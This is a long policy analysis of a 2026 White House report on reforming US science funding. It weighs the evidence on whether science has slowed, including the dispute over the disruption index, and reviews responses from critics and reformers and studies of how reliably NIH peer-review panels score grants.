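The most direct challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026). Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything that stops a good idea from reaching the market looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues instead count patents, using 45 years of records on American companies, and find that patents per unit of research input have risen on average. Asterisk, discussing an earlier draft, puts the rise at about 50 percent since 1977, though the figures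 are too noisy to be sure there was an increase. The number of breakthrough patents per research dollar has tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The weakening has been in the part of company growth that patents can't explain.

If they are right, the problem is in markets, perhaps because innovative companies find it harder to take business from established ones, and changing how NSF picks grants would do little to fix it. But patents record what companies invent, so they are a poor measure of whether university scientists are making fewer fundamental discoveries, which is closer to what worries Kratsios.

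### The dispute over disruptive papers

For science itself, Kratsios relies on a 2023 paper in Nature by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk. They analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents across six decades, according to the University of Minnesota, and concluded that both had become much less disruptive. A disruptive paper, in their sense, makes earlier work obsolete. They measure this with the CD index, which sorts later papers into three groups:

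CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 2, the score is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 2), or 0.4. Scores run from −1 to 1.

The formula fails when a database is missing a paper's reference list. No later paper can then count toward B or R, so a single later citation gives even an ordinary paper a score of F/F, which is 1, the maximum for disruption.

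Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that this had happened on a large scale. A bug in plotting software had omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 from the original charts of the score distribution, though they stayed in the analysis. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. They argue that such errors are more common in older records, so average scores fell as the databases improved.

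Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that much of this problem lies in the database their critics used for papers. It had about three times as many entries without references as the database Park and colleagues used, and a fifth of the entries they could check were not research. They found 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Curious George books. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues looked up, 48 were also in the database behind the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references recorded correctly there. Their reply answers the criticism about papers better than the one about patents, because both teams used the same patent data.

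Park and colleagues then applied their critics' statistical model, which adjusts for missing references, to the original data. Scores for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That is a small drop on a scale from −1 to 1, and it would look nearly flat on a chart drawn to show the original decline. But most papers have very similar scores, so a gain of 0.082 would lift a middling paper to the 93rd percentile. This partly explains how one team can report that the decline has nearly disappeared while the other reports that it is large.

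Nature published both sides of the dispute on 12 August 2026, three weeks after the White House report. By then Holst and colleagues had softened their title to say that data errors "can partially drive" the measured decline. Their university, VUB in Brussels, still announced that almost the entire decline disappears, while INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that its team had refuted the criticism. Kratsios could not have cited the Nature exchange, but the first version of the criticism had been public since early 2024, and he cites the 2023 paper twice without mentioning that criticism.

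The index has a separate problem. As scientists publish more papers, more later papers might cite one of a given paper's references, so R grows and the score falls even if the science is just as original. The Economist reports that Alexander Petersen and colleagues, after allowing for this, found that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) also cites work showing that the 2023 patent data lacked many citations, and that several fields of computing-related patents became more disruptive once researchers restored the missing citations.

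However, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some examine the wording of patents, the features of cars and mobile phones, or recordings of Brazilian forró music rather than citations. The compilers include Park, Leahey and Funk, so they are hardly neutral, but they list exceptions too. Papers on AI became more disruptive after 2014, for example, and so did papers on fetal surgery. The compilers also object that Petersen's data begin in 1995, after the steepest part of the decline. On balance, the average paper has probably become less disruptive, but by much less than the 2023 charts showed.

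The average score can fall even if the number of breakthroughs does not. In one study in the inventory, covering 41 million papers, the share with a positive score fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Vincent Larivière calculates that the number of papers per researcher roughly doubled between 1996 and 2023 (quoted in Matthews, 2025, *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?*). Much of the decline could therefore come from growth in routine papers while the number of important ones held steady.

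That would still support Kratsios's complaint that universities, by rewarding quantity, encourage scientists to cut their work into the smallest publishable pieces. It would also mean that a much larger scientific workforce is producing about as many breakthroughs as a smaller one once did, much as Bloom found. Other measures in Clancy's review also suggest that science has slowed. Before the 1970s, nearly 90 percent of science Nobel prizes went to discoveries published in the previous 20 years, but the share is now closer to half.

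### Older scientists and newcomers

Kratsios describes an "incumbency tax" on young scientists. Between 1980 and 2008, the average age of scientists leading NIH grants rose from 39 to 51, and the average age of first-time winners rose from 36 to 42. He thinks scientists learn to avoid risk during the long wait, in what should be their most creative years.

Kratsios's best evidence that senior scientists hold others back is a 2019 study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues of fields in which a star biomedical researcher died unexpectedly. A sudden death is unrelated to whether the field was about to change anyway, so a shift afterward is probably due at least partly to the star's absence. He says that outsiders' contributions surged after the death and that their papers were more likely to become highly cited.

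This is good evidence that a dominant scientist can keep rivals out of a field, but it doesn't show how. Stars may influence which grants panels fund, but they also influence journals and hiring, and some outsiders may prefer not to compete with a famous rival. A golden ticket would help only those outsiders who had applied for a grant and been turned down by a panel.

The evidence on age is weaker. Kratsios acknowledges that longer training may reflect greater specialization. A 2026 paper in Science reported that scientists' work becomes less disruptive as their careers go on, and linked this to the lack of mandatory retirement. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index used for that finding, which is also at the center of the dispute over the Nature paper.

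Kratsios also cites Johan Chu and James Evans, who found in 2021 that attention in large fields settles on a fixed set of famous papers. This could hold newcomers back, but Chu and Evans attribute the pattern to the size of the field. If they are right, the pattern would appear under any method of awarding grants, as long as the field kept growing.

### How much time goes to paperwork

Kratsios describes the paperwork burden in three ways. In the summary of his report, he writes that researchers "often spend half their time" on paperwork and administrative tasks, and a page later that this work takes up nearly half their working hours. In the first chapter, where he cites a 2018 faculty survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, he says that investigators spend nearly half of their *federally funded research time* on paperwork. The partnership is a group of universities and federal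 agencies that works to reduce the burden of grants.

The third version makes a much smaller claim. Consider a professor who works 50 hours a week and spends 20 of them on federally funded research. Nearly half of those 20 hours is between nine and ten hours, or less than a fifth of her week, while half of her total working time would be 25 hours. Losing more than a day a week is still a serious waste of a trained scientist, but it is much less than the summary describes.

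Kratsios doesn't say how much of this time goes to writing applications and how much to following the rules on grants already won. The difference matters for his remedies because an application of a few pages would save scientists some of the two to four months he says a proposal can take, but they would still have to follow the accounting, safety and reporting rules once the money arrives.

Kratsios cites a count by the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research universities, of at least 270 new federal requirements on research grants between 1991 and January 2025. These have probably taken some of researchers' time, though the count does not measure how many hours each one takes, and a single survey cannot show that the burden has grown. The federal government imposed the requirements and could remove many of them without changing the review panels. This is one of the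 more persuasive parts of his case, because senior scientists can pass such work on to junior colleagues, while someone running a new, small lab usually cannot.

### The argument about accountability

Kratsios bases his claim that agencies face no consequences for bad choices on an argument about incentives, and offers no study to support it. He argues that an investor who keeps backing the wrong companies runs out of money, but an agency faces no penalty for rejecting a breakthrough or for funding years of safe work that changes nothing. Scientists who receive grants often sit on the panels that award them, which he thinks preserves their shared biases.

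His strongest example is a celebrated 2009 paper on Alzheimer's disease. By 2012 other researchers had failed to reproduce its results, and the drug company behind the research, which had its own money at stake, had stopped developing treatments based on it. Academic scientists kept citing the paper, more than 800 times in all, and the journal did not retract it until 15 years after publication.

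Kratsios concludes from this that science funding must be accountable to elected officials. He wants the government to set priorities and leave scientists free to design and carry out the research. At the House hearing on 22 July, he also agreed with the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, that the National Academies, which advise the government on science, need more federal oversight. Eos reports that Babin had raised concerns about the transparency of the Academies' recent report on climate attribution. The Academies do not award NIH or NSF grants, so Kratsios was applying his argument to scientific advice as well as funding.

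Kratsios agrees with Bush that government should fund the basic research that private investors neglect. Nobody can judge that kind of research by its profits after five years, which weakens the comparison with investors. The drug and chip industries weaken it further, because companies there face strong market discipline and still show some of the steepest recorded falls in research productivity.

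### Industry and China

Kratsios says American companies now spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and higher education combined. He concedes that most of this has historically gone to late-stage product development, but says company spending on basic research has also grown quickly over the past two decades and now rivals that of universities. He therefore wants federal agencies to concentrate on what neither companies nor university labs do well.

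That is a reasonable case for adjusting the government's role, but it isn't evidence of a slowdown. Research also doesn't necessarily become bolder when it moves to companies. One study in Wu and colleagues' inventory followed 143,000 AI researchers and found that those who moved to industry produced less disruptive and less novel papers the longer they stayed. Companies may keep some of their best results secret, so papers probably understate what these researchers achieved.

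Kratsios writes that China's research spending has risen in twenty years from a negligible fraction of the American level to full parity "by some metrics". He uses purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower cost of researchers' salaries and new buildings in China. This is a sensible way to compare how much research each country can buy at home, though it somewhat overstates what China can buy when its labs import equipment at world prices.

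China's rise gives the United States good reason to worry about its lead. It is weaker evidence for changing how agencies choose projects, because China has matched the United States in how much it spends on research. Clancy reports that Chinese companies also need more and more research to achieve the same percentage growth, so China seems to be catching up despite falling returns. According to a VoxEU column on Bloom's findings, falling research productivity calls for large increases in research effort, whereas the administration's proposed cuts would reduce it.

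### From slowdown to cause

Kratsios admits that a slowdown in mature fields "may be inevitable", since scientists tend to make the easier discoveries first, but he offers two historical counterexamples. One of Max Planck's professors told him physics was nearly finished, and Planck went on to help found quantum mechanics. In the late nineteenth century, many doctors thought medicine was close to perfection, before research hospitals and better medical schools transformed it.

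Both stories show that experts are bad at telling when a field is exhausted. Only the second supports his argument about institutions, because Planck, in the first, needed a new idea more than a new kind of grant. In the White House press release, Kratsios said that America had adapted to the postwar world by "reinventing our scientific institutions" and must do so again. But the institutions created then included the agencies and review panels he now wants to change, and much of the progress he celebrates happened under them.

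Kratsios also writes that agencies have kept their processes "essentially unchanged for decades". If so, those processes alone cannot explain why science advanced faster in 1960 than in 2010. Another possible cause is tougher competition for grants, which he thinks pushes panels toward the least divisive ideas. Researchers could test this by checking whether the same panels choose safer work in years when money is short.

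If panels were the main cause, progress should have slowed most where panels choose the research, but the evidence so far doesn't fit that well. Returns have also fallen at chipmakers and drug companies, where managers decide what to work on. Clancy finds the same decline among companies in Germany, China and the United States, although the three countries fund science differently. Wu and colleagues include a study of Japanese woodblock prints, which grew less disruptive over time although review panels played no part in them.

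Kratsios could reply that a failure in university science might eventually slow every industry, because companies depend on it. To support that, he would need to show that industries close to panel-funded research slowed more than the rest, and he doesn't try. There are also other explanations. Clancy mentions an aging scientific workforce, companies' retreat from basic science, and the growing use of citations to judge scientists. Jay Bhattacharya, who became director of NIH in 2025, and his coauthor Mikko Packalen favor the last of these. Wu and colleagues add larger teams, remote collaboration and the amount that a scientist now has to learn. They also list peer review that suppresses unorthodox work, so Kratsios's suspicion has some research behind it, but they conclude that no single explanation is definitive.

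The most convincing evidence would come from comparing similar scientists funded in different ways. Kratsios cites one such comparison, in which scientists with long, flexible grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute produced high-impact papers at nearly twice the rate of similarly accomplished scientists with federal money. A randomized trial of the kind he wants metascience units to run would provide stronger evidence. Both kinds of study would be worthwhile even if science had not slowed, because a panel that rejects good, risky ideas wastes money even in a field that is advancing quickly.

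## What opponents and sympathetic reformers say

Few opponents disputed Kratsios's evidence that science has slowed. They argued mostly about what the administration was already doing to research and what it might use his report to justify. Metascience researchers and several policy groups liked many of his methods, some of which they had proposed themselves, but doubted that agencies could make them work under present conditions.

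### Promises and cancelled grants

Zoe Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on OSTP's FY2027 Research Priorities*, told Kratsios on 22 July that big promises "mean nothing when agencies act capriciously". Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, accused agencies of cancelling grants midway, delaying awards for months after merit review, and blacklisting institutions. If Lofgren is right, the memo's call for longer grants is much weaker, because scientists with five-year grants can take bigger risks only if they trust the agency to keep paying for all five years.

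Lofgren also cited figures from the Association of American Universities (AAU) showing that its members, which are major research universities, had admitted 13 percent fewer American PhD applicants for fall 2026 than a year earlier. Donovan adds that American applications rose 3 percent over the same period, so a lack of interest does not explain the drop.

Kratsios's measure of success is whether researchers in ten years are free to pursue questions they cannot pursue now. Donovan replies that a student who fails to get a PhD place has already lost that freedom, as have scientists under pressure to change their plans to suit the administration. He advises policy experts to give the report "not much" time and to watch the cancellations, delays and new grant rules instead.

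That advice looks less sound after the autumn's announcements, since NSF has tied several new programs to the memo. The argument about distraction also has little bearing on whether golden tickets or fast grants are good ideas. In Physics World's *Critics deride US administration's 'golden age of science' report*, Tess DeBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, makes the narrower point that "no amount of experimentation" can make up for dramatically reduced funds. Someone who wants the experiments could agree with her.

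Democrats pressed Kratsios on whether the new programs were using money that Congress had meant for other research. Lofgren asked him where nearly $1 billion from NSF's research directorates had gone, and whether any of the $5 billion he had just announced for the Genesis Mission came from NSF's appropriation. He answered, "I'm not familiar with those details", and referred her to NSF, according to House Science Committee Democrats (2026). In August, Lofgren and George Whitesides, also a California Democrat, asked for a full briefing on Grand Research Challenges. *Lofgren, Whitesides Demand Transparency on OSTP Initiative Funded with NSF Money* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026) describes the challenges as an OSTP initiative. About a month later, NSF said it would run a series of challenges under that name.

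*White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that committee Republicans were generally pleased with the emphasis on AI, innovation and research security. According to *House and Senate Committees Hold Hearings on the State of American Science*, by COSSA, which represents social science associations, members of both parties feared that China would overtake the United States, but they disagreed about whether the administration's grant policies would help prevent it.

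### Companies and universities

Donovan compares the report to a private equity firm's case for carving up a company. He thinks universities are the target and that politically favored projects, above all large AI firms, stand to benefit. He also says the Energy Department is paying for the Genesis Mission with money from its existing science programs.

Jeremy Berg, who once led the NIH institute for general medical sciences, told The New York Times that the administration was trying to turn research funding into "a venture capital model", Eos reports. Lofgren, who comes from Silicon Valley, told Kratsios that "government is not VC", because venture capital there depends on government-funded fundamental research. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, told Physics World that Kratsios and Trump "want to destroy universities" and have "no respect for basic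 research".

The memo offers little support for the criticism about basic research. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) asks agencies to raise the share of money going to foundational research. An agency that wants to significantly expand later-stage development must explain why the work would not happen without federal support.

A larger share can still mean less money. Suppose an agency spends $6 billion of a $10 billion budget, or 60 percent, on foundational research. If it raises the share to 65 percent while its budget falls to $8 billion, foundational research gets $5.2 billion. Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist who sat on NSF's governing board until the administration dissolved it, told Science that the plan underinvests in fundamental research. He could be right even if every agency followed the memo.

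The critics have a stronger case when they say the plan favors research that companies want. Kratsios and Vought tell agencies to give priority to projects that bring in money from companies, philanthropies, states or foreign partners, partly because they see such money as a sign of "market validation". They also want agencies to consider using "commercial urgency" alongside scientific merit when deciding who may use federal research facilities. A group studying the early universe probably could not find a corporate partner as easily as a group developing a battery material.

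It is harder to tell from the texts whether universities would lose money overall. In *A better mythology for science?*, Pirtle (2026), a former federal engineer who now works on science policy at Arizona State University, is unsure that Kratsios is calling for less university research. He points to a line in the report describing universities as "essential for training scientists and pursuing fundamental questions". He thinks their funding could even grow alongside newer institutions if Congress keeps rejecting the president's proposed cuts.

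### Outside review as a safeguard

Opponents also value panels as a protection against favoritism. An official who wants to reward an ally or punish a critic has to explain why the award went against the written scores of scientists outside the agency. If one person makes the choice, there may be no such scores.

Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says in the group's *New Trump Administration Report Sets the Stage for Further Political Interference in Science* (2026) that the administration would replace independent expert review with "politically appointed decision-makers". The methods in the White House report mostly give power to reviewers, scientists and program managers, not to political appointees. Jones told Eos that she reads the report "in the context of everything else this administration has done", which includes a June proposal from OMB to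 give political appointees final approval of grants.

Together, the two plans make her concern more reasonable. A political appointee could more easily pressure one program officer than a dozen outside scientists. Kratsios and Vought ask for strict conflict-of-interest rules, but those rules cover a decision-maker's ties to applicants, not pressure from a superior. Donovan sees a contradiction in Kratsios praising "permissionless innovation" while the administration makes scientists seek permission from appointees.

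Jones also worries about money that bypasses universities. She says universities have robust systems of accountability that might not cover researchers elsewhere. An X-Lab could set up its own system, but it would have to do so while hiring staff and starting work.

Neal Lane, the former NSF director who criticized X-Labs, told Physics World that the administration cannot credibly claim to support "gold standard science" without peer review. The memo would keep review panels, but the White House press release is worded more bluntly, so it is understandable that he read the plan as ending peer review.

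At the hearing, Democrats asked whether political control had already begun. Kratsios replied that "the White House is not involved in which proposals get funded" at NSF, FedScoop reports. Whitesides said his office had information to the contrary. NSF did not answer McKenzie's question about whether political appointees were taking part in grant decisions.

### How universities and scientific societies responded

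The strongest opposition from academic organizations came from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a labor union. In *AAUP, AFT Reject Trump's Radical Plans to Overhaul Scientific Research Funding*, their presidents, Wolfson and Weingarten, say the plan "robs universities of research money" and gives it to AI and private companies, though this is a possible result, not a decision already made. They agree that the research system "faces serious challenges", but want reforms that strengthen scientific independence and offer to work with policymakers of any party.

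The Bayh-Dole Coalition defends the Bayh-Dole Act, the 1980 law that lets universities own and license inventions from federally funded research. Bayh-Dole Coalition (2026) endorses the report's proposals for faster reviews, less red tape and long grants with all the money committed at the start, but objects to giving grants directly to scientists instead of their institutions. Universities have specialists who patent discoveries and find companies to develop them, and the coalition fears that scientists would have to take on this work without the necessary expertise. It says other countries have tried giving scientists that responsibility, with much less success. The coalition exists to promote the present arrangement, so its objection is unsurprising, but it raises a practical problem that any plan to fund scientists directly would have to solve.

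AAU, the universities' main research association, gave OSTP its views in December 2025, seven months before the report. According to Agarwal's *AAU Outlines Priorities for Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise*, the association supported the ARPA-style agencies, suggested that some competitions treat risk as a reason to fund a project, and applauded the Genesis Mission. Kratsios later proposed some of what AAU had asked for. AAU also warned against political interference in grants and complained that recent White House budgets had given ARPA-style agencies a lower priority.

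Other organizations mostly described the report. ASME's *OSTP Report Outlines New Vision for the U.S. Research Enterprise* takes no position. Cobb writes that FASEB has identified at least 47 issues in the report that bear on its work, but her summary neither supports nor opposes the plan. FASEB's members have a lot at stake because Kratsios and Vought want to shift money toward the physical sciences and engineering. Pierce's summary for medical colleges reports scientists' concern that the changes could hurt research universities and academic medical centers and be used to justify further cuts to NIH.

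According to Eos, Kratsios's recommendations largely match those of Marcia McNutt, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences. In June, she urged scientists to understand industry's needs better and to use AI to make research more efficient. Neither of these points, the only two Eos mentions, is about replacing panels.

### Where many of the ideas came from

Kratsios credits "a growing community of researchers, philanthropists, and policymakers" with a decade of work on how science operates, and he draws heavily on that work. At least five of his endnotes cite publications from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, on subjects from indirect costs to awarding some NSF grants by lottery. Two more cite the X-Labs proposal by Caleb Watney, who works there.

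Kratsios also cites the original 2020 proposal for focused research organizations, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published. He cites an essay on metascience by Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu when he remarks that an institution's shape determines the science it produces. For fast grants, he cites an account by the people who ran the private program. He also cites an unpublished paper by Stuart Buck of the Good Science Project, which campaigns for changes in research funding.

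The memo also draws on reformers' ideas. Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to keep "gap maps" of important problems that nobody is working on, and to consult them when choosing what to fund. Convergent Research, the nonprofit that launches focused research organizations, published such a map in 2025, and Kratsios cites it in the report. The memo does not list lotteries among its experiments, although the Institute for Progress had published a plan for testing them at NSF.

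This history makes it hard to believe that the administration invented these methods as a pretext for attacking universities. Nature reported on NSF's interest in golden tickets in 2023, under President Biden. Donovan himself complains that much of the report is old, since ARPA agencies date from 1958 and X-Labs differ little from national laboratories. But an administration can adopt ideas conceived in good faith for a bad reason, so their age does not show how it will use them.

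According to Pirtle, Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress said he was excited about the metascience units, new institutions, fast grants and prizes. His praise is not an independent endorsement, because his colleagues had argued for several of these ideas. The reformers' doubts are more informative than their praise, because the reformers want the plan to succeed.

### Good methods, difficult conditions

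The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) says it urged OSTP before the report to reward risk-taking and experimentation in agencies. It then welcomed the report as "a timely, constructive contribution". But its *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* concludes that success depends on "what federal agencies can actually accomplish". A metascience unit needs authority, money and trained staff, and FAS thinks weaknesses in all three could threaten the idea.

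It recommends an interagency committee to review and approve experiments, and a fellowship to place experts inside agencies for limited terms. It also recommends that the government designate one agency as a testbed, where a failed experiment would not threaten a core mission. These proposals address a gap in the memo, which calls for agencies to consider metascience capabilities but leaves them to find the people and money.

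FAS also says OMB's proposed grant rules conflict with the lighter and faster system that Kratsios wants. It asks the government to weigh the costs and benefits of major reforms and to introduce them in an order that gives agencies and universities time to adapt.

Pirtle worries that even a well-funded reform could fail to change daily work. He distinguishes the "high church" of science policy (the White House and Congress) from the "low church" (the thousands of federal employees who run programs). Mid-career program officers often do much to steer a field, and many of these employees ignore proclamations from above. He thinks they need time to study and discuss the new ideas before they can use them well.

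He also warns that managers underestimate how much unwritten knowledge government teams have. A team that has run grant competitions for years may know which reviewers are careful and which projects are likely to run late. If an agency breaks up the team to save money, the knowledge leaves with its members, and a new metascience unit could not easily recover it.

Economist Matt Clancy is more hopeful in *Tentative agreement on how science should be supported?* (2026). He sees growing agreement that agencies should take more initiative in choosing problems, support science in more varied ways, and collect better evidence on what works. He cites Buck, Aishwarya Khanduja and Hiya Jain, who point out that the memo can compel action because OMB has authority over spending. Donovan, by contrast, expects the report to do little except shape the conversation.

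Clancy finds further support in the interviews Faherty did for his report on NSF. Most of the people Faherty spoke to thought well of NSF and wanted to defend it against proposed cuts. They also liked that its program officers have real power, and they seemed more open to metascience than the scientists he had interviewed about NIH for a 2022 report. This is encouraging for the reformers, but it is limited evidence, because Faherty interviewed dozens of people, including Clancy himself, and did not survey scientists at large.

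### Two stories about science policy

The reformers' unease is clearest in an interview that Clancy quotes from The New Atlantis, a journal about science and society. Its editor, Ari Schulman, told M. Anthony Mills of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that the administration has two stories about science. One, which Schulman calls "practically a love letter to science", is about making research more reliable, restoring public trust, cutting paperwork and helping young scientists.

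The other is "the crackdown", whose targets include diversity programs, elite universities and whole areas of research, such as mRNA vaccines and pandemic preparedness. It comes with proposals for deep budget cuts.

Mills traces the contradiction to the president's coalition of populists, social conservatives, national conservatives, the technology right, the Make America Healthy Again movement and science reformers. Clancy finds this more convincing than the idea of a secret plan to break the system and then rebuild it. The groups want different things and have influence in different places, so the resulting policies can undermine one another.

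A similar turn at NIH had already disappointed reformers. The New Atlantis' *The New NIH Director Has His Work Cut Out for Him* describes the choice of Jay Bhattacharya, a longtime reform advocate, as part of a "historic opportunity" to overhaul the agency. Those hopes "gave way to something else" in the two months before he took office in 2025.

Competition between factions cannot fully explain the conflicting policies, because Vought signed a memo asking for long, secure grants while his own office, OMB, was proposing rules that would make grants easier to terminate. Reformers who hope their faction will win the argument therefore also need OMB to act consistently with the memo.

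Schulman also asked whether someone like Kratsios can change scientific culture from the top, including how ordinary scientists reason and see themselves. Clancy sees a partial answer in Faherty's interviews, which suggest that many scientists are already willing to try new methods. But scientists' willingness to join an experiment depends partly on whether they trust the people running it, and the crackdown makes that trust harder to earn.

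### Five disputed questions

The administration, its opponents and the sympathetic reformers disagree on five main questions.

| Question | Administration | Opponents | Sympathetic reformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well do panels pick research? | Well for established lines of work, poorly for unusual ideas | Well enough to remain the standard | Agencies should measure this |
| Do the alternatives pick better? | They suit risky work and early-career scientists better | Some are old ideas, and some weaken a safeguard | They are promising, but agencies need to test them |
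| Would AI speed up science? | The Genesis Mission aims to double research productivity within a decade | AI helps with some tasks but cannot replace curiosity-driven research | It depends on good data, infrastructure and trained people |
| Who should control the choices? | Elected officials should set priorities, and scientists should design the research | Independent experts should guide them, without political interference | Capable program officers should have more discretion |
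| What will happen to budgets and universities? | Universities remain essential but should compete with other kinds of institution | Cuts will continue, and money will move to companies | New methods will need steady funding and experienced staff |

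## How well peer review panels pick research

Kratsios complains that panel reviewers contradict one another, can't tell which good proposals will prove exceptional, mark down unusual ideas, and take too long. Strong evidence shows that reviewers disagree. Their scores do predict results, but only weakly among the best proposals. Limited evidence suggests that reviewers are biased against novelty, and panels cause only part of the delay.

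### Agreement between reviewers

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues re-created NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree at all about the applications' quality, either in their scores or in their written critiques. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent from one application to the next, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

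All 25 applications had won NIH funding, some only after revision, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with other good ones. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, explain why this matters. They measure agreement by its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals:

reliability = variation in quality / (variation in quality + variation from reviewers' errors)

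If the variation in quality is 1 and the variation from errors is 2, reliability is 1/3, or 0.33. If a study includes only the best proposals, the variation in quality might shrink to 0.1. Reliability would then drop to 0.1/2.1, or 0.05, even though the reviewers are as accurate as before.

Erosheva and her coauthors therefore looked at the full range, using a random sample of 2,076 applications for R01 grants from 2014 to 2016, including unsuccessful ones. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34. NIH usually assigns three reviewers, and averaging their scores lets some of their errors cancel out. If r is the reliability of one reviewer, the reliability of n reviewers is:

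n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For three reviewers this gives 1.02/1.68, or 0.61, which counts as good by a common rule of thumb in psychology.

The narrow range probably explains much, but not all, of Pier's result. If the original panels were as reliable as this sample suggests, keeping only the top 18 percent of applications would lower a single reviewer's reliability from 0.34 to about 0.2. Pier's estimate was zero, and the upper end of its margin of error was 0.14, still below 0.2.

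Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used a somewhat wider range of proposals in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*. They had 412 scientists score 48 R01 applications, with about 26 reviewers for each. NIH had funded half of the applications at the first attempt and the other half only after revision. For the second group, reviewers saw the original, unsuccessful version. Scores for overall impact, which matter most, had a reliability of 0.2 with three reviewers, and reaching 0.5 would take 12. Because every project in the study eventually won a grant, the sample contained few very weak proposals, so reliability is probably higher than 0.2 across all NIH applications.

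The largest recent study found similar levels of disagreement outside the United States. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders, and the reliability of an application's average score ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

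Hesselberg and colleagues also found that reviewers who habitually disagreed with the rest of their panel accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so dropping a few erratic reviewers would do little to reduce it. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the topic disagreed about 15 percent more than ordinary panel members. Some of this disagreement may be useful, since specialists can notice different strengths and flaws.

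Discussion can make members of a panel agree with each other without making different panels agree. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that in simulated NIH panels, agreement between members rose from 0.08 before discussion to 0.67 afterward, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussion, agreement between different panels judging the same applications was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The applications were successful ones, so the study does not show whether panels disagree this much about weak ones.

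Reviewers elsewhere seem to agree more. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* describes high agreement, even before they met, among the experts (nearly always three per proposal) who judge applications to a European Union program for researchers' training and careers. It attributes this partly to the high quality of the proposals. That makes the agreement less reassuring, because reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high mark will agree closely without helping the funder choose between them.

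Kratsios is therefore right that individual reviewers often contradict one another. But funders average several scores, and across all applications that average is considerably more reliable than any one reviewer's score. It is least reliable among the strongest proposals, where funders make most of their decisions.

### Scores and later results

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so a more important test is what the funded research goes on to produce. Li and Agha published the largest such test in 2015, using more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants whose scores were one standard deviation apart, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. The grants with the worse scores led to:

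- 15 percent fewer citations
- 7 percent fewer publications
- 19 percent fewer high-impact publications
- 14 percent fewer patents that built on the research

The pattern held after the researchers accounted for each scientist's earlier publications and grants, institution, degrees and career stage, so the panels apparently learned something from the proposals that NIH could not have learned from a résumé.

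Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 of these grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Within this range, the score explained only about 1 percent of the variation in citations. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half would have a better score than one picked at random from the less-cited half about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible percentile, 17 percent produced no citations.

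Both results can be true, because a score may predict little about any one grant and still be useful across thousands. In Fang's data, each one-point improvement in percentile score was associated with about 9.6 more citations on average. At that rate, a grant at the 5th percentile would receive about 96 more citations than one at the 15th, a large gap when the median grant received about 128. But individual grants typically differed by hundreds of citations from the number their scores predicted.

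The true gap may be smaller. Scientists cite more papers than they used to, and NIH's cutoffs have become stricter, so newer grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. Grants with scores below the cutoff also often have their budgets reduced, which could hurt their results however good the idea is.

Fang's narrow range of scores also weakens the relationship between scores and later results. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.5 across all applications, where 1 is a perfect relationship. The scores would explain 25 percent of the variation in results (0.5 squared). If a researcher looked only at the top fifth of scores, the correlation would fall to about 0.26, and the scores would explain only 7 percent. The data would no longer show how well the panel separated the top fifth from the rest, which is its most useful work.

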